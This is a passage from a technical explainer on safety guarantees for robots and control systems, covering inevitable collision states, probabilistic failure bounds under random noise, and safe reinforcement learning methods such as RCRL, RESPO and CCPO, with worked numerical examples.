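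Althoff, Althoff and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that so many states in a crowd may count as inevitable collision states that the robot stops too often. Their probabilistic program predicts a spread of possible positions for each person and looks for the braking manoeuvre with the lowest chance of a collision. It can also assume that people will try to avoid the robot.

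Althoff and colleagues simulated a robot moving at 0.5 m/s towards three people coming the other way at up to the same speed. They generated 100 random situations for each of eight starting distances, up to 1.7 metres, and discarded those with a collision risk below 1%. In one example, the estimated risk was 40% if the people ignored the robot and 18% if they tried to avoid it. Avoidance made the most difference at one of the starting distances, where it cut the estimated risk by an average of 48%. This fits Fraichard's conjecture that people do much of the avoiding, but it is weak evidence because Althoff and colleagues chose how hard the simulated people would try to avoid the robot and did not measure this in real crowds.

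The risk figures are approximate. In each short time interval, the program counts only the person most likely to hit the robot. If three people each had an independent 20% chance of hitting it, the true risk would be 49%, but the program would use 20%. It then multiplies the chances of avoiding a collision in successive intervals as if they were independent, which can make the estimated risk too high.

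### Is stopping safe?

PassAvoid and many other controllers use stopping as their fallback. Parthasarathi and Fraichard point out that a moving object can still hit a robot that has stopped safely.

The compactor is an extreme case of this. The robot's starting state was already an inevitable collision state, so no other policy would have saved it, and the example doesn't show that stopping was a mistake. The hallway is a better test, because a robot that stops in the middle is in the obstacle's path, while one that keeps moving until it reaches the pocket is safe. Kim and colleagues therefore counted only the pocket and the goal as places where a plan could end.

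An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so it needs a different fallback, such as flying in circles. Bekris notes that circling keeps the aeroplane inside a known disc, which makes it easier to check an endless manoeuvre for collisions.

In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff require every plan to end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. Standing still behind a stopped vehicle is one such state. They work backwards from it in small time steps, adding to the set of safe states those from which the car can reach the set without a collision. To make this fast enough for use on the road, they replace the full calculation with formulas for safe following distances and for swerving into the next lane.

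Pek and Althoff treat a stopped car as safe because they assume that other drivers follow traffic rules by keeping a safe distance, not reversing in their lane, and not accelerating while being overtaken. A driver who hits the back of a queue breaks these rules, and Pek and Althoff say that the self-driving car would not be accountable for such a crash. The guarantee therefore does not cover some collisions that could injure the car's passengers just as badly as the ones it covers.

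### Absolute safety and the freezing robot

A formal guarantee applies only under its stated operating conditions. Hsu and colleagues note that the car industry calls these conditions the *operational design domain*, which may restrict where, when and in what traffic a vehicle may drive. For a robot among people, the conditions would include a limit on how fast anyone moves. The guarantee therefore does not demand the "absolute safety" that critics object to, even though the growing discs seem to support their objection, since no robot can avoid people who may go anywhere.

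Another objection is that a robot with such a guarantee will be too cautious to move. Hsu and colleagues say this "freezing robot" problem was common in the early years of robots that moved among people. Its severity depends on the same operating conditions.

Suppose a passively safe robot travels at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². It takes one second to stop and travels half a metre in that time. If people walk at no more than 1.5 m/s, it needs 2 metres of clear space ahead. If they may run at 5 m/s, it needs 5.5 metres, which it will seldom find in a busy station. With only 2 metres clear, it would have to slow to about 0.4 m/s to allow for runners. The designer can let the robot go faster by assuming that nobody runs, but the guarantee no longer applies if someone does.

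## A system with random disturbances: the chance of ever failing

The safety guarantee for the robot among people required assuming a limit on how fast anyone moves. Many disturbances have no such limit. Engineers often model gusts and sensor noise with a normal distribution, in which large values are rare but no value is impossible. A designer then has to ask how likely the system is to fail within a given period.

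### A system that always fails in the end

Let the state be a single number x, such as how far a machine has drifted from its target. At each step,

next x = x + u + w

The system fails if x leaves the range from −3 to 3. The controller can choose any u from −3 to 3, and the noise w is drawn independently at each step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The best control is u = −x. It cancels the present drift, so the next state is w. Any other choice would centre the next state away from zero and make it more likely to land outside the range. Cancelling the drift also doesn't make later failure more likely, because the controller can do the same from every state in the constraint set.

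The system then fails whenever w is beyond ±3, which has a chance of 0.27% at each step. The chance of surviving N steps is 0.9973 to the power N:

| Steps | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.73% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 370 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | about 2 in a trillion |

On average, the first failure comes after about 370 steps. The chance of surviving forever is zero under any policy. Endless noise sequences that stay within ±3 exist, but their total probability is zero.

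Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that unbounded noise drives a system out of any bounded set, because a large enough disturbance eventually occurs. In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) give an example like the one above but with limits of ±1. That system has at least a 30% chance of failing at each step, so it has only about a 2% chance of lasting ten steps.

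### Cutting off the noise

Now suppose the noise cannot go beyond ±3. The same control, u = −x, then keeps the system safe forever. Removing the most extreme 0.27% of the noise has raised the chance of surviving forever from 0 to 1. If the cut-off were ±3.1, the system would fail about once in 1,300 steps, and that chance would be 0 again.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a general version of this result. They consider systems with a fixed controller, a compact constraint set, and noise that has known bounds and can come arbitrarily close to any value within them. Such a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the constraint set contains a *robust invariant set*, which the system never leaves once inside, whatever values the noise takes.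 With a cut-off of ±3, the range from −3 to 3 is such a set. With a cut-off of ±3.1, no such set exists, so the system eventually fails from every starting state.

An engineer may not be able to tell from recorded data which case applies. There is about a 76% chance that 100 samples of the original noise will all lie within ±3, so the engineer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the noise has a limit.

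### Four promises

With random disturbances, "safe" can mean at least four things. The table shows which of these definitions the example system can satisfy, where δ is the permitted chance of failure.

| Promise | With normal noise | With noise cut off at ±3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe forever for all disturbances within known bounds | does not apply, as there are no bounds | yes |
| Safe forever with probability 1 − δ | no, for any δ below 1 | yes, even with δ = 0 |
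| Safe over N steps with probability 1 − δ | for 1,000 steps, only if δ is at least 93.3% | yes, even with δ = 0 |
| Safe at each step with probability 1 − δ | yes, with δ = 0.27% | yes, even with δ = 0 |

Hsu and colleagues note that the first two promises are equivalent when δ = 0 and the noise can take any value within its bounds.

The per-step promise sounds strong, since 99.73% is a high probability, but the same system has only a 6.7% chance of completing 1,000 steps.

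The probability of failure at each step doesn't determine the probability that a run ever fails. Suppose that at each of 100 steps, 1% of runs are in failure. If the same runs are in failure at every step, only 1% of runs ever fail. If failures at different steps are independent, about 63% of runs fail at least once. If a different 1% of runs is in failure at each step, with no run failing twice, every run fails.

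An engineer who doesn't know how failures cluster can only add up the chances at each step, which gives a chance of failure of at most Nδ over N steps. Guaranteeing 99% safety over 1,000 steps this way requires the chance of failure at each step to be no more than 0.001%. The example would meet that standard if the limits on x and u were both about 4.42 instead of 3.

### A recursion for the chance of ever failing

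Let φ(s) be the probability that the system ever fails if it starts in state s and follows a given policy. Then

φ(s) = 1 if s is in the failure set

φ(s) = the expected value of φ(next state) otherwise

To see why, consider a state s outside the failure set. A trajectory from s ever fails exactly when the part from the next state onwards does. If the next state is s′, this happens with probability φ(s′), because the chance of future failure depends only on the current state. Averaging φ(s′) over the possible next states gives φ(s). Ganai and colleagues write the same recursion as a maximum of two terms, one of which is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere.

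Suppose that in each minute of flight, a drone returning home in gusty weather has a 2% chance of crashing, a 10% chance of landing safely and an 88% chance of still being in the air. Once landed, it is safe forever. Then

φ(flying) = 0.02 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.88 × φ(flying)

which gives φ(flying) = 0.02/0.12, or about 17%. The drone therefore has an 83% chance of being safe forever, even though every minute of flight is risky, because the risk ends when it lands. In the earlier example the risk never ends. The recursion there is φ = 0.0027 + 0.9973φ, and its only solution is φ = 1.

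With the noise cut off at ±3, the equation becomes φ = φ, which any constant satisfies. As with the safety value function, the starting guess determines which solution the calculation reaches. The right guess is 1 in the failure set and 0 everywhere else. After k rounds, the result is the chance of failing within k steps, which rises with k towards the true φ, the smallest non-negative solution.

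The recursion finds the lowest chance of failure any policy can achieve by using the action with the lowest expected φ at each state. Where that chance is zero, the system can stay safe forever with probability 1. Ganai and colleagues warn that requiring a zero chance of failure is often impractical, because in many random systems even the best policy has some chance of failing from a large share of states.

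### Why average margins mislead

Replacing the value of the next state with its average in the earlier recursion for the safety value function V does not ensure safety, because the average can be positive even when some outcomes are failures. Suppose an action leads to a margin of +1 nine times in ten and −1 one time in ten. The average is +0.8, so a controller that accepts any average of zero or more will take the action, although one run in ten fails.

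If the margins in the successful runs were +10 instead of +1, the average would rise to 8.9, but one run in ten would still fail. An action that leads to +0.1 in 99% of runs and −20 in the other 1% has an average of about −0.1. The controller would reject this action and accept the one that fails ten times as often.

The recursion for φ also takes an average, but of a quantity that is 1 for every trajectory that fails and 0 for the rest, so the result is the probability of failure. A worst-case calculation avoids the error differently, by using the lowest possible margin.

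### Bounds over a finite horizon

If the margin has an upper limit, its average puts an upper bound on the chance of failure. In the first example above, the margin is never more than 1 and its average is 0.8. If more than 20% of runs had a negative margin, the average would be below 0.8, so at most 20% of runs can fail, and in fact 10% do.

Ville's inequality extends this idea to whole trajectories. If a quantity is never negative and its expected next value is never above its present value, it has at most a 1-in-10 chance of ever exceeding ten times its starting value. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 10% chance of ever holding more than £10.

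*Bounding Stochastic Safety* sets out how to use this for safety. Suppose that the margin h never exceeds B, and that its expected next value is always at least αh, for some α between 0 and 1. Then

chance of failing within K steps ≤ 1 − αᴷ h(x₀)/B

where x₀ is the starting state. If the expected margin can instead fall by up to c per step, the bound is 1 − (h(x₀) − cK)/B.

Such bounds can be very loose. For the system with normal noise, take h = 9 − x², which is zero at ±3 and never exceeds 9. Under u = −x, the expected next margin is 8, so c = 1. Starting from x = 0, the bound on the chance of failure over K steps is K/9. Over ten steps this is more than 100% and therefore uninformative, while the true chance is 2.7%.

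Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, tighten such bounds by applying Ville's inequality to a nonlinear function of the margin. The fourth power of 9 − h, which is x⁸, works well here. Its expected value at the next step is 105, compared with 6,561 at the edge of the constraint set. Their formula gives a bound of 105K/6,561, or 16% over ten steps, which is informative but still six times the true figure.

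Freedman's inequality applies even if the margin has no upper limit, but it requires limits on the margin's variance and on how far the margin can fall below its expected value in one step. Suppose a margin starts at 5 and cannot exceed 10. Its expected value never falls, its standard deviation at each step is at most 0.1, and it never drops more than 1 below its expected value. Over 100 steps, Ville's inequality bounds the chance of failure at 50%, while the formula that Cosner and colleagues derive from Freedman's inequality bounds it at 0.3%. They also applied their bound to a simulated two-legged robot walking around an obstacle, where Ville's inequality does not apply because the distance to the obstacle has no upper limit. Their bound does not cover the example with normal noise, because a single draw can reduce the margin by any amount.

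Ville's inequality can also bound the chance of failure over all time. Suppose a robot backs away from a wall by 1 metre per step on average, with normal noise of standard deviation 1 metre. If x is its distance from the wall, the expected value of e^(−2x) after the next step equals its present value, and e^(−2x) reaches 1 when the robot hits the wall. The chance of ever hitting the wall is therefore at most e^(−2x₀), where x₀ is the starting distance, or 0.25% from 3 metres. Failure isn't certain here because the robot can keep moving further from the wall, whereas normal noise would eventually push it out of any bounded set it had to stay in.

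### Guarantees from recorded noise

These bounds require some knowledge of the noise distribution, such as its mean or variance. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, use recorded samples instead, though they assume that the system's dynamics are known. Their program looks for a barrier function that meets its condition for every recorded disturbance. If the function has m adjustable coefficients and the number of independent samples is at least

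(2/ε)(ln(1/η) + m)

then, with confidence 1 − η, a new disturbance keeps the system in the certified set with probability at least 1 − ε, from every state in that set. With 15 coefficients, ε = 1% and η = 0.1%, this takes 4,382 samples. The 99.9% confidence concerns whether the samples were representative, while the 99% probability concerns the next disturbance.

Over k steps, the guaranteed probability falls to (1 − ε)ᵏ. In one example, it was about 95% over five steps and would be only 37% over 100. The certified set in that example covered 65% of the constraint set, compared with 45% for a worst-case method.

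The method in the later paper by Wu and colleagues, which contains the theorem about robust invariant sets, avoids this decline in the same way as the landing drone. The program first uses the known noise bounds to find a robust invariant set, then uses samples to certify the chance of reaching that set safely within K steps. The guarantee of (1 − ε)ᴷ holds for all time because the system stays safe forever once it reaches the set.

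In one of their examples, the state is a point in a disc of radius 1. Each step multiplies the point's position by 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d, where r is its distance from the centre and d is noise between −1 and 1. If d is always 1, the point moves outwards whenever r² is above 0.1, so the worst-case safe region covers only 10% of the disc. But d has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a value of 1 is about 14 standard deviations from the mean.

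When the system starts at a distance of 0.45, outside the worst-case region, the method guarantees at least a 94% chance of staying in the disc forever. The earlier method's guarantee drops below 5% after 100 steps. The new certified region covers 87% of the disc, but the guarantee is weak for many of its states. The region with at least an 80% chance of staying safe covered about 43% of the disc, averaged over three runs.

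### Which guarantee suits high stakes?

Hsu and colleagues argue that probabilistic guarantees suit uncertain settings with limited stakes, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that may occasionally bump into something. They consider these guarantees less suitable for driving. Many dangerous events are rare because they are extreme, so a car could fail every time one happened and still look safe in the statistics.

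Cosner and colleagues object that worst-case methods make systems too cautious because they guard against hostile disturbances that are uncommon in practice. Their example is the system next x = 0.99x + d, where d is between −1 and 1. The worst-case analysis guarantees only that x, starting from zero, stays above −100. But x gets close to −100 only if d stays near −1 for hundreds of steps in a row. If the disturbances are independent and uniformly distributed, the standard deviation of x settles at about 4.

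Much of this disagreement comes from assuming that disturbances are independent from one step to the next. Independent noise will practically never push the same way 400 times in a row, but a steady wind or a faulty sensor easily can. A probabilistic guarantee that assumes independence would then put the chance of failure far too low.

Each kind of guarantee also needs evidence that may be hard to get. Worst-case methods need a reliable bound on the disturbance. An engineer who wrongly assumes that normally distributed noise stays within ±3 can prove the first example safe forever, but it will fail after about 370 steps on average. Probabilistic methods need evidence about rare events. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one trip in a million ends in failure takes about three million trips without a failure. The number of trips also matters, because a fleet that makes a million trips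 a day, each with a 99.999% chance of being safe, will still have about ten failures a day.

For high-stakes systems, a worst-case guarantee is therefore the better choice when physics limits the disturbance, such as how hard the car ahead can brake. If the disturbance has no physical limit, the designer should also estimate the chance that it will exceed the assumed bound at any point in the mission. In the example with normal noise, the chance of exceeding ±3 at least once in 1,000 steps is 93.3%.

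## Reinforcement learning agents: the worst moment against the average cost

A reinforcement learning program learns its policy from a reward it receives at each step, such as one for progress towards a goal. If the policy must also be safe, the designer has to express safety in a form the program can learn from. Most designers use an average, which guarantees much less than persistent safety.

### A budget for harm

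The usual formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Besides the reward r, each state has a cost c, which is positive in the failure set and zero elsewhere. The program looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ) ] ≤ χ

Here E is the average over starting states and chance events, γ is a discount factor just below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and χ is a budget the designer chooses.

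Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. Without discounting, a budget of 0.1 allows a crash in one episode out of ten. The crashes may come at random, or the policy may be safe from nine of ten equally likely starting states and crash every time from the tenth, even if a better policy could avoid those crashes. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 230 counts as 0.099, so a policy can crash in every episode and stay within the budget if it lasts 230 steps first.

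Yu and colleagues object that an expected cost spreads the danger of one moment over the whole trajectory, whereas a car has to keep its distance at every moment. They add that choosing the budget takes engineering intuition and that the right value varies by task. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) also point out in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* that as violations become rare, the program gets less and less information about how to avoid them.

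Hao and colleagues also call the formulation simple and scalable, which explains much of its popularity. It suits harms that add up. For a robot working near a radioactive source, the total dose over a shift matters more than the dose in any one minute. But the budget limits only the average over shifts, so the robot could exceed it on some of them. Yu and colleagues show that persistent safety can cover such cases too. The designer includes the remaining budget in the state and uses it as the margin. Exceeding the budget then counts as a failure, so the limit applies to every run.

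A budget of exactly zero is an exception. Ganai and colleagues prove that a policy's expected cost from a state is zero if and only if the policy is persistently safe from that state. Costs are never negative, so their sum, discounted or not, is zero only if every cost is zero.

A zero budget is hard to learn with, though. Many programs enforce a budget through a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight on cost. The policy maximises reward minus the weighted cost, and the program raises the weight when the cost is over budget and lowers it when under. The cost can never be under a budget of zero, so the weight never falls. When Ganai and colleagues tried a zero budget with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method of this kind, it had few violations, but its reward was close to zero.

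### Constraining the worst moment

Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2022, still maximises expected reward but replaces the budget with

V^π(s) ≥ 0 for every starting state s in the maximal safe set

where V^π(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts at s and follows policy π. From doomed states, where no policy can meet this condition, the method ignores reward and only minimises the worst violation.

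Because the doomed states aren't known in advance, Yu and colleagues use a neural network to compute a separate multiplier for each state. Take a car approaching a wall. Far from the wall, the policy meets the condition easily, so the multiplier stays low and the car's behavior depends mainly on the reward. Closer in, the multiplier rises until the policy brakes in time. If the car is already doomed, nothing the policy does can satisfy the condition, and the multiplier climbs to a cap so high that the reward hardly matters. If all states shared a single multiplier, one doomed starting state would raise it for every state.

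Yu and colleagues prove that their program converges to a locally optimal policy. If the starting states used in training cover the maximal safe set, that policy is persistently safe from every state in the set. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions. It also assumes learning rates on separate scales, highest for the value estimates, lower for the policy and lowest for the multipliers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their neural networks, which work on continuous states, don't meet these conditions.

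The first test used a point moving along a line, with limits on its position, speed and acceleration. The learned safe set closely matched the one computed on a grid. In a harder test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle that spanned heights from 0 to 2 metres while staying between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, so parts of the circle were out of bounds.

| Method | Stayed within the limits | What the drone did |
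|---|---|---|
| RCRL | yes | followed the circle accurately wherever it was allowed to |
| Barrier function | yes | only moved horizontally |
| Safety index (a hand-designed function of distance and speed) | no | flew above the upper limit, then moved horizontally |
| Cost budget with a multiplier | no | earned more reward than RCRL |
| Fixed penalty in the reward | no | earned more reward than RCRL |

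The barrier function was unlikely to perform well in this test because its settings let the drone approach a height limit at no more than a tenth of the remaining distance per second, which is 5 centimetres per second in the middle of the corridor. The test shows that a badly chosen barrier function reduces performance, but not that barrier functions do so in general.

Yu and colleagues also trained simulated robots that sensed obstacles through lidar, with up to 112 inputs. RCRL had the fewest violations and earned about as much reward as the barrier and safety-index methods, or more. The paper gives these results mostly as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. Early in training, RCRL had more violations because it explores the edge of the safe set, and it is designed to make only the finished policy safe.

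### Chance, and the way back to safety

A year later, Ganai and colleagues published RESPO (Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization), designed to fix several weaknesses of RCRL. One is that RCRL assumes the environment and the policy are both deterministic.

Another weakness of RCRL is that it can fail to favor a return to safety after a violation. Suppose a drone has left its permitted zone. One policy would bring it back, with violations of 5, 4 and then 0 at every later step, while another would give a violation of 5 at every step forever. The worst violation is 5 in both cases, so RCRL rates the two policies equally. It also learns slowly, because an improvement anywhere except at the worst moment leaves the value unchanged.

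RESPO uses the discounted sum of costs instead, which is much lower for the policy that returns to safety. This helps only with failures that a system can recover from, such as breaking a speed limit, and not with a car crash.

To handle chance, RESPO estimates φ*(s), the probability that the system ever fails from s under the safest policy. It then maximises

E[ (1 − φ*)·(expected reward) − φ*·(expected cost) ]

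and requires zero cost with probability 1 − φ*. If the safest policy has a 20% chance of failing, reward gets a weight of 0.8 and cost a weight of 0.2.

The program has to estimate this probability for the safest policy while following other policies. Ganai and colleagues therefore make the estimate change more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier. When they made the estimate change ten times faster or slower, the reward fell by about half, and at a hundred times the reward was close to zero.

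For systems without chance, they prove that if some policy can get back to safety in finitely many steps, the best policy under their objective will do so too, provided γ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the case. Suppose a robot outside its zone can return through ten steps in a row that each cost 1, after which it is safe forever. Or it can stay where it is and incur a cost of 1 now and every 20 steps after that. The discounted totals are:

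| γ | Return to safety | Never return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.999 | 10.0 | 50.5 |

The program picks the lower total, so it returns only when γ is 0.999. Ganai and colleagues used 0.99 in their experiments.

They demonstrated the return to safety with the same moving point that Yu and colleagues had used. Starting from doomed states, RESPO brought the point back to the maximal safe set and RCRL did not. But they scored every violation as 1, whatever its size, so RCRL could not lower the worst violation from those states. With the graded margin that Yu and colleagues used, RCRL would at least have limited how far the point went out of bounds, though its objective would still not have rewarded bringing the point back.

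The main experiments compared RESPO with seven other safe-learning methods on six simulated tasks, with five runs each. RESPO had no violations in a running task and almost none in two others, one of which added random noise to a drone's motion. In a task where a robot had to press buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, RESPO still had some violations, but RCRL had more than three times as many and earned only slightly more reward. PPO-Lagrangian, with a positive budget, settled at the permitted number of violations in both tasks with lidar robots. Its formulation allows violations up to the budget, which is a problem when the violations are collisions.

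In another test, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel one at a time. They had to avoid the walls, keep at least 0.5 metres apart and, if possible, stay within 0.8 metres of each other to communicate. RESPO prioritised avoiding the walls, and its drones reached their goals without touching a wall, though they broke both distance limits for a while. The drones hit the wall under all three methods compared with RESPO.

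### Improving reward and safety in the same step

Since 2023, researchers have also worked on how the program should change its policy when reward and safety conflict. Hao and colleagues describe methods that gradually expand a learned safe region, explore only inside the current policy's safe region, or adjust the conflicting policy updates directly. Their own method from November 2026, Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO), combines a learned measure of risk with adjusted updates.

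The risk measure starts from a score u(s), which is zero in the constraint set and rises towards 1 as a violation gets larger. The risk F of following the policy from s is then

F(s) = u(s) + γ·(1 − u(s))·F(next state)

averaged over the policy's actions. F is zero exactly where the policy never leads to failure. If u could only be 0 or 1, F would equal γᴺ for a failure N steps away. If u rises very gently instead, F behaves like a discounted sum of costs. The measure can therefore be set anywhere between time to first failure and total harm.

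At each update, the program estimates which change to the policy's parameters would increase reward fastest, and which would reduce risk fastest. Suppose the policy has two parameters and these directions are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). They conflict because a step along either one makes the other objective worse. CCPO removes from each direction the part that opposes the other, which leaves (½, ½) and (0, 1). Adding these gives (½, 1½), and a small step that way improves both reward and risk. Hao and colleagues prove that this works in general for small enough steps if the directions are exact, but in practice the program has to estimate them from samples.

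One of their tests is the braking car from earlier with a task added. The car has to avoid the obstacle while keeping down a cost that depends on its speed, its braking and how abruptly its braking changes. This problem is simple enough to compute the best possible result. After 1,600 updates, the methods did as follows from 15 starting states:

| Method | Safe from all 15 starts | Average gap to the optimum |
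|---|---|---|
| CCPO | yes | 1.05% |
| CPO (constrained policy optimisation, a cost-budget method) | yes | 39.44% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CUP (other cost-budget methods) | no | – |

In a further evaluation, CCPO's average gap was 1.42% and its worst was 4.90%. The boundary it learned followed the true braking curve except in regions it had rarely visited. This is a strong result on a very small problem, with two state variables and 15 starts. Hao and colleagues didn't compare CCPO with RCRL or RESPO, so the evaluation doesn't show whether it improves on them.

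CCPO was also tested on four simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The table gives violation rates and rewards averaged over five runs. Feasible region iteration is one of the methods that expand a learned safe region.

| Robot | CCPO | CPO | Feasible region iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 4.9%, reward 23.7 | 50.2%, reward 22.4 | 4.8%, reward 18.1 |
| Car | 0.5%, reward 28.6 | 46.9%, reward 12.7 | 6.6%, reward 30.7 |
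| Four-legged robot | 0.3%, reward 25.1 | 4.8%, reward 25.7 | 8.3%, reward 10.1 |
| Racing car | 4.5%, reward 13.9 | 26.1%, reward 17.7 | 83.6%, reward 25.9 |

CCPO's violation rates are much lower than the budget method's, but none is zero, and for two robots they are still between 4% and 5%. Unlike RESPO's theory, CCPO's also assumes that the environment is deterministic.

### What discounting does to the worst moment

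RCRL, RESPO and CCPO all discount the future in their safety estimates as well as in their rewards. For the safety value function, the usual discounted recursion is

V(s) = (1 − γ)·margin(s) + γ·min{ margin(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

With γ = 1, this is the recursion used for the braking car. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Fisac and colleagues with introducing the discount in 2019 so that a program could learn the values from experience.

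Learning needs the discount because a neural network starts with arbitrary values, and without a discount the errors in those values can persist forever, as they could for the whole-number car. With the discount, each round multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of values by γ or less. Mathematicians call this a *contraction*, and it ensures that there is only one solution. According to *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019), the calculation can therefore start from any function, and the effect of a wrong start will fade over time.

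That one solution is not the true safety value, however. Suppose the margin is +1 at every step until an unavoidable failure, where it becomes −1 and stays there. At the failure, V = −1. One step earlier, V = (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ. Each further step back halves nothing and adds nothing new except another factor of γ on the gap between V and 1, so at k steps before the failure

V = 1 − 2γᵏ

The true value is −1 at each of these steps, because failure is unavoidable throughout. But the discounted value becomes positive once γᵏ drops below one half. This happens seven steps before the failure with γ = 0.9, and 69 steps before it with γ = 0.99.

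*λ-Reachability* interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step, which helps explain the error. With γ = 0.99, a failure 69 steps away has only about a 50% chance of happening before the episode ends. The discounted value averages over episodes that reach the failure and episodes that end before it, so discounting reintroduces an average.

Moving γ closer to 1 pushes the error further into the future but makes learning slower:

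| γ | A difference of 5 between two starting guesses, after 100 rounds | A certain failure looks safe from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | at most 0.0001 | 7 steps away |
| 0.99 | at most 1.8 | 69 steps away |
| 0.999 | at most 4.5 | 693 steps away |

These distances hold only when the margin before the failure is as large as the violation. With larger margins, the error appears much sooner. For example, the whole-number car 9 units from the wall at speed 5 will hit it in four steps even under full braking, so the state's true value is −1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is +0.86, which wrongly marks the state as safe. With γ = 0.99, the calculation classifies this state correctly, but it still classifies as safe a car 35 units away at speed 9, which will hit the wall in eight steps.

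In a deterministic system, discounting can make states look safer than they are, but never less safe, because the recursion mixes in the present margin, which is never lower than the true value. For a safety filter, this error is more dangerous than that of the undiscounted recursion, whose wrong solutions are always too cautious.

RESPO's estimate of the failure probability has a similar problem. The program multiplies the estimate for the next state by γ, so with γ = 0.99 it treats a failure that is certain to happen in 69 steps as a 50% risk.

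### Ways to correct the error

The error disappears as γ approaches 1, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses this limit to justify its discounted method. But any γ used in practice still makes some states look safe when failure is already unavoidable. For emergency braking, where a failure is seconds away, a high γ may be enough.

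A different form of discounting gets the sign right for every γ. It multiplies the margin t steps ahead by γᵗ and then takes the minimum, instead of mixing margins. Since γᵗ is positive, multiplying by it cannot turn a negative margin positive. In the example above, the value k steps before the failure is −γᵏ, which is negative for every k.

*A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) explains the drawback of this. Along a safe trajectory, the discounted margins shrink towards zero, so the value is zero everywhere in the maximal safe set. A filter therefore can't use the value to distinguish a state near the set's boundary from one far inside. Distant failures are also hard to detect, because with γ = 0.99, a doomed state 500 steps from failure has a value of −0.007, which a neural network could easily estimate as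 zero. CCPO's risk measure has the same weakness. In theory it is zero only for safe states, but the smoothed version that Hao and colleagues use is slightly above zero even for those, so they have to choose a small threshold.

Choi and colleagues propose looking at where trajectories come from instead of where they lead. Their value function starts from a given set and identifies the states that a trajectory can reach only by passing through that set. The function stays positive inside the resulting region, has a unique solution and can serve as a barrier function if it is smooth enough. But the method grows a region outwards from the starting set, so it doesn't directly give the maximal safe set.

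El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, criticise earlier discounted methods for changing what the value implies about reachability. They propose a discounted recursion that keeps the boundary between positive and negative values in the right place, and report that its results closely match conventional solutions.

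Feng and colleagues don't need a discount, because their backward calculation starts at the end of a fixed horizon, where the values are known.

### Does safety have to cost performance?

Some loss of reward is unavoidable if the task requires unsafe behaviour. The drone that had to follow a circle partly outside its height limits could not score as well as one that ignored them. It is fairer to compare a safe agent's reward with the best that any safe policy can earn. On most benchmarks that optimum is unknown, so CCPO's low reward with the racing car could be due to the safety requirement or to a shortcoming of the method. The optimum is known for the braking test, where CPO and CCPO were both safe. CPO was 39% from the optimum and CCPO was 1% from it, so most of CPO's loss came from the method rather than the need to be safe.

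Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that a program learning under a safety filter can earn as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy, if the filter is permissive enough. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the program proposes an action and the filter determines what happens. The filter keeps the system safe whatever the program proposes. A safe policy never proposes an action that leaves the maximal safe set, so a filter that blocks only those actions never interferes with it. The policies available under the filter are therefore exactly the safe ones, and the best of them earns exactly as much as the best safe policy.

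This depends on several conditions:

- The system has to start in the maximal safe set, and the filter has to be correct. A filter based on a discounted value can let the system into a doomed state.
- The filter has to allow everything the best safe policy would do. If a filter kept the whole-number car at least 5 units from the wall, no amount of training could teach it to park 2 units away.
- The filter's decision must depend only on the current state and the proposed action, so that ordinary learning methods still apply.
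- The program has to find the best policy eventually. The result doesn't say how long this takes, and many learning methods guarantee only a local optimum.

Barrier functions often fail the second condition. The cruise-control filter braked earlier than necessary, which ruled out some faster but still safe ways of driving.

The filter also needs to stay in place after training. During training, it corrects every unsafe action the policy proposes before it does any harm, so the policy may never learn to avoid proposing such actions. If an engineer then removes the filter, the policy could drive straight into the wall.

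## A robot arm lifting an open bag: reachability in a learned model

In every case so far, a designer could write failure as a formula, usually as a distance dropping below zero. Nobody has such a formula for a robot arm spilling sweets from an open bag. It would have to cover every sweet, the folds of the bag and the forces between them, and the robot's cameras can't see inside the bag. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table.

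If the arm grips the closed end of the bag and jerks it upwards, the sweets will fall out whatever the arm does next, but for a moment the images still look normal. A detector that checks only the current image finds the failure set but misses these doomed states, so it detects the spill too late to prevent it.

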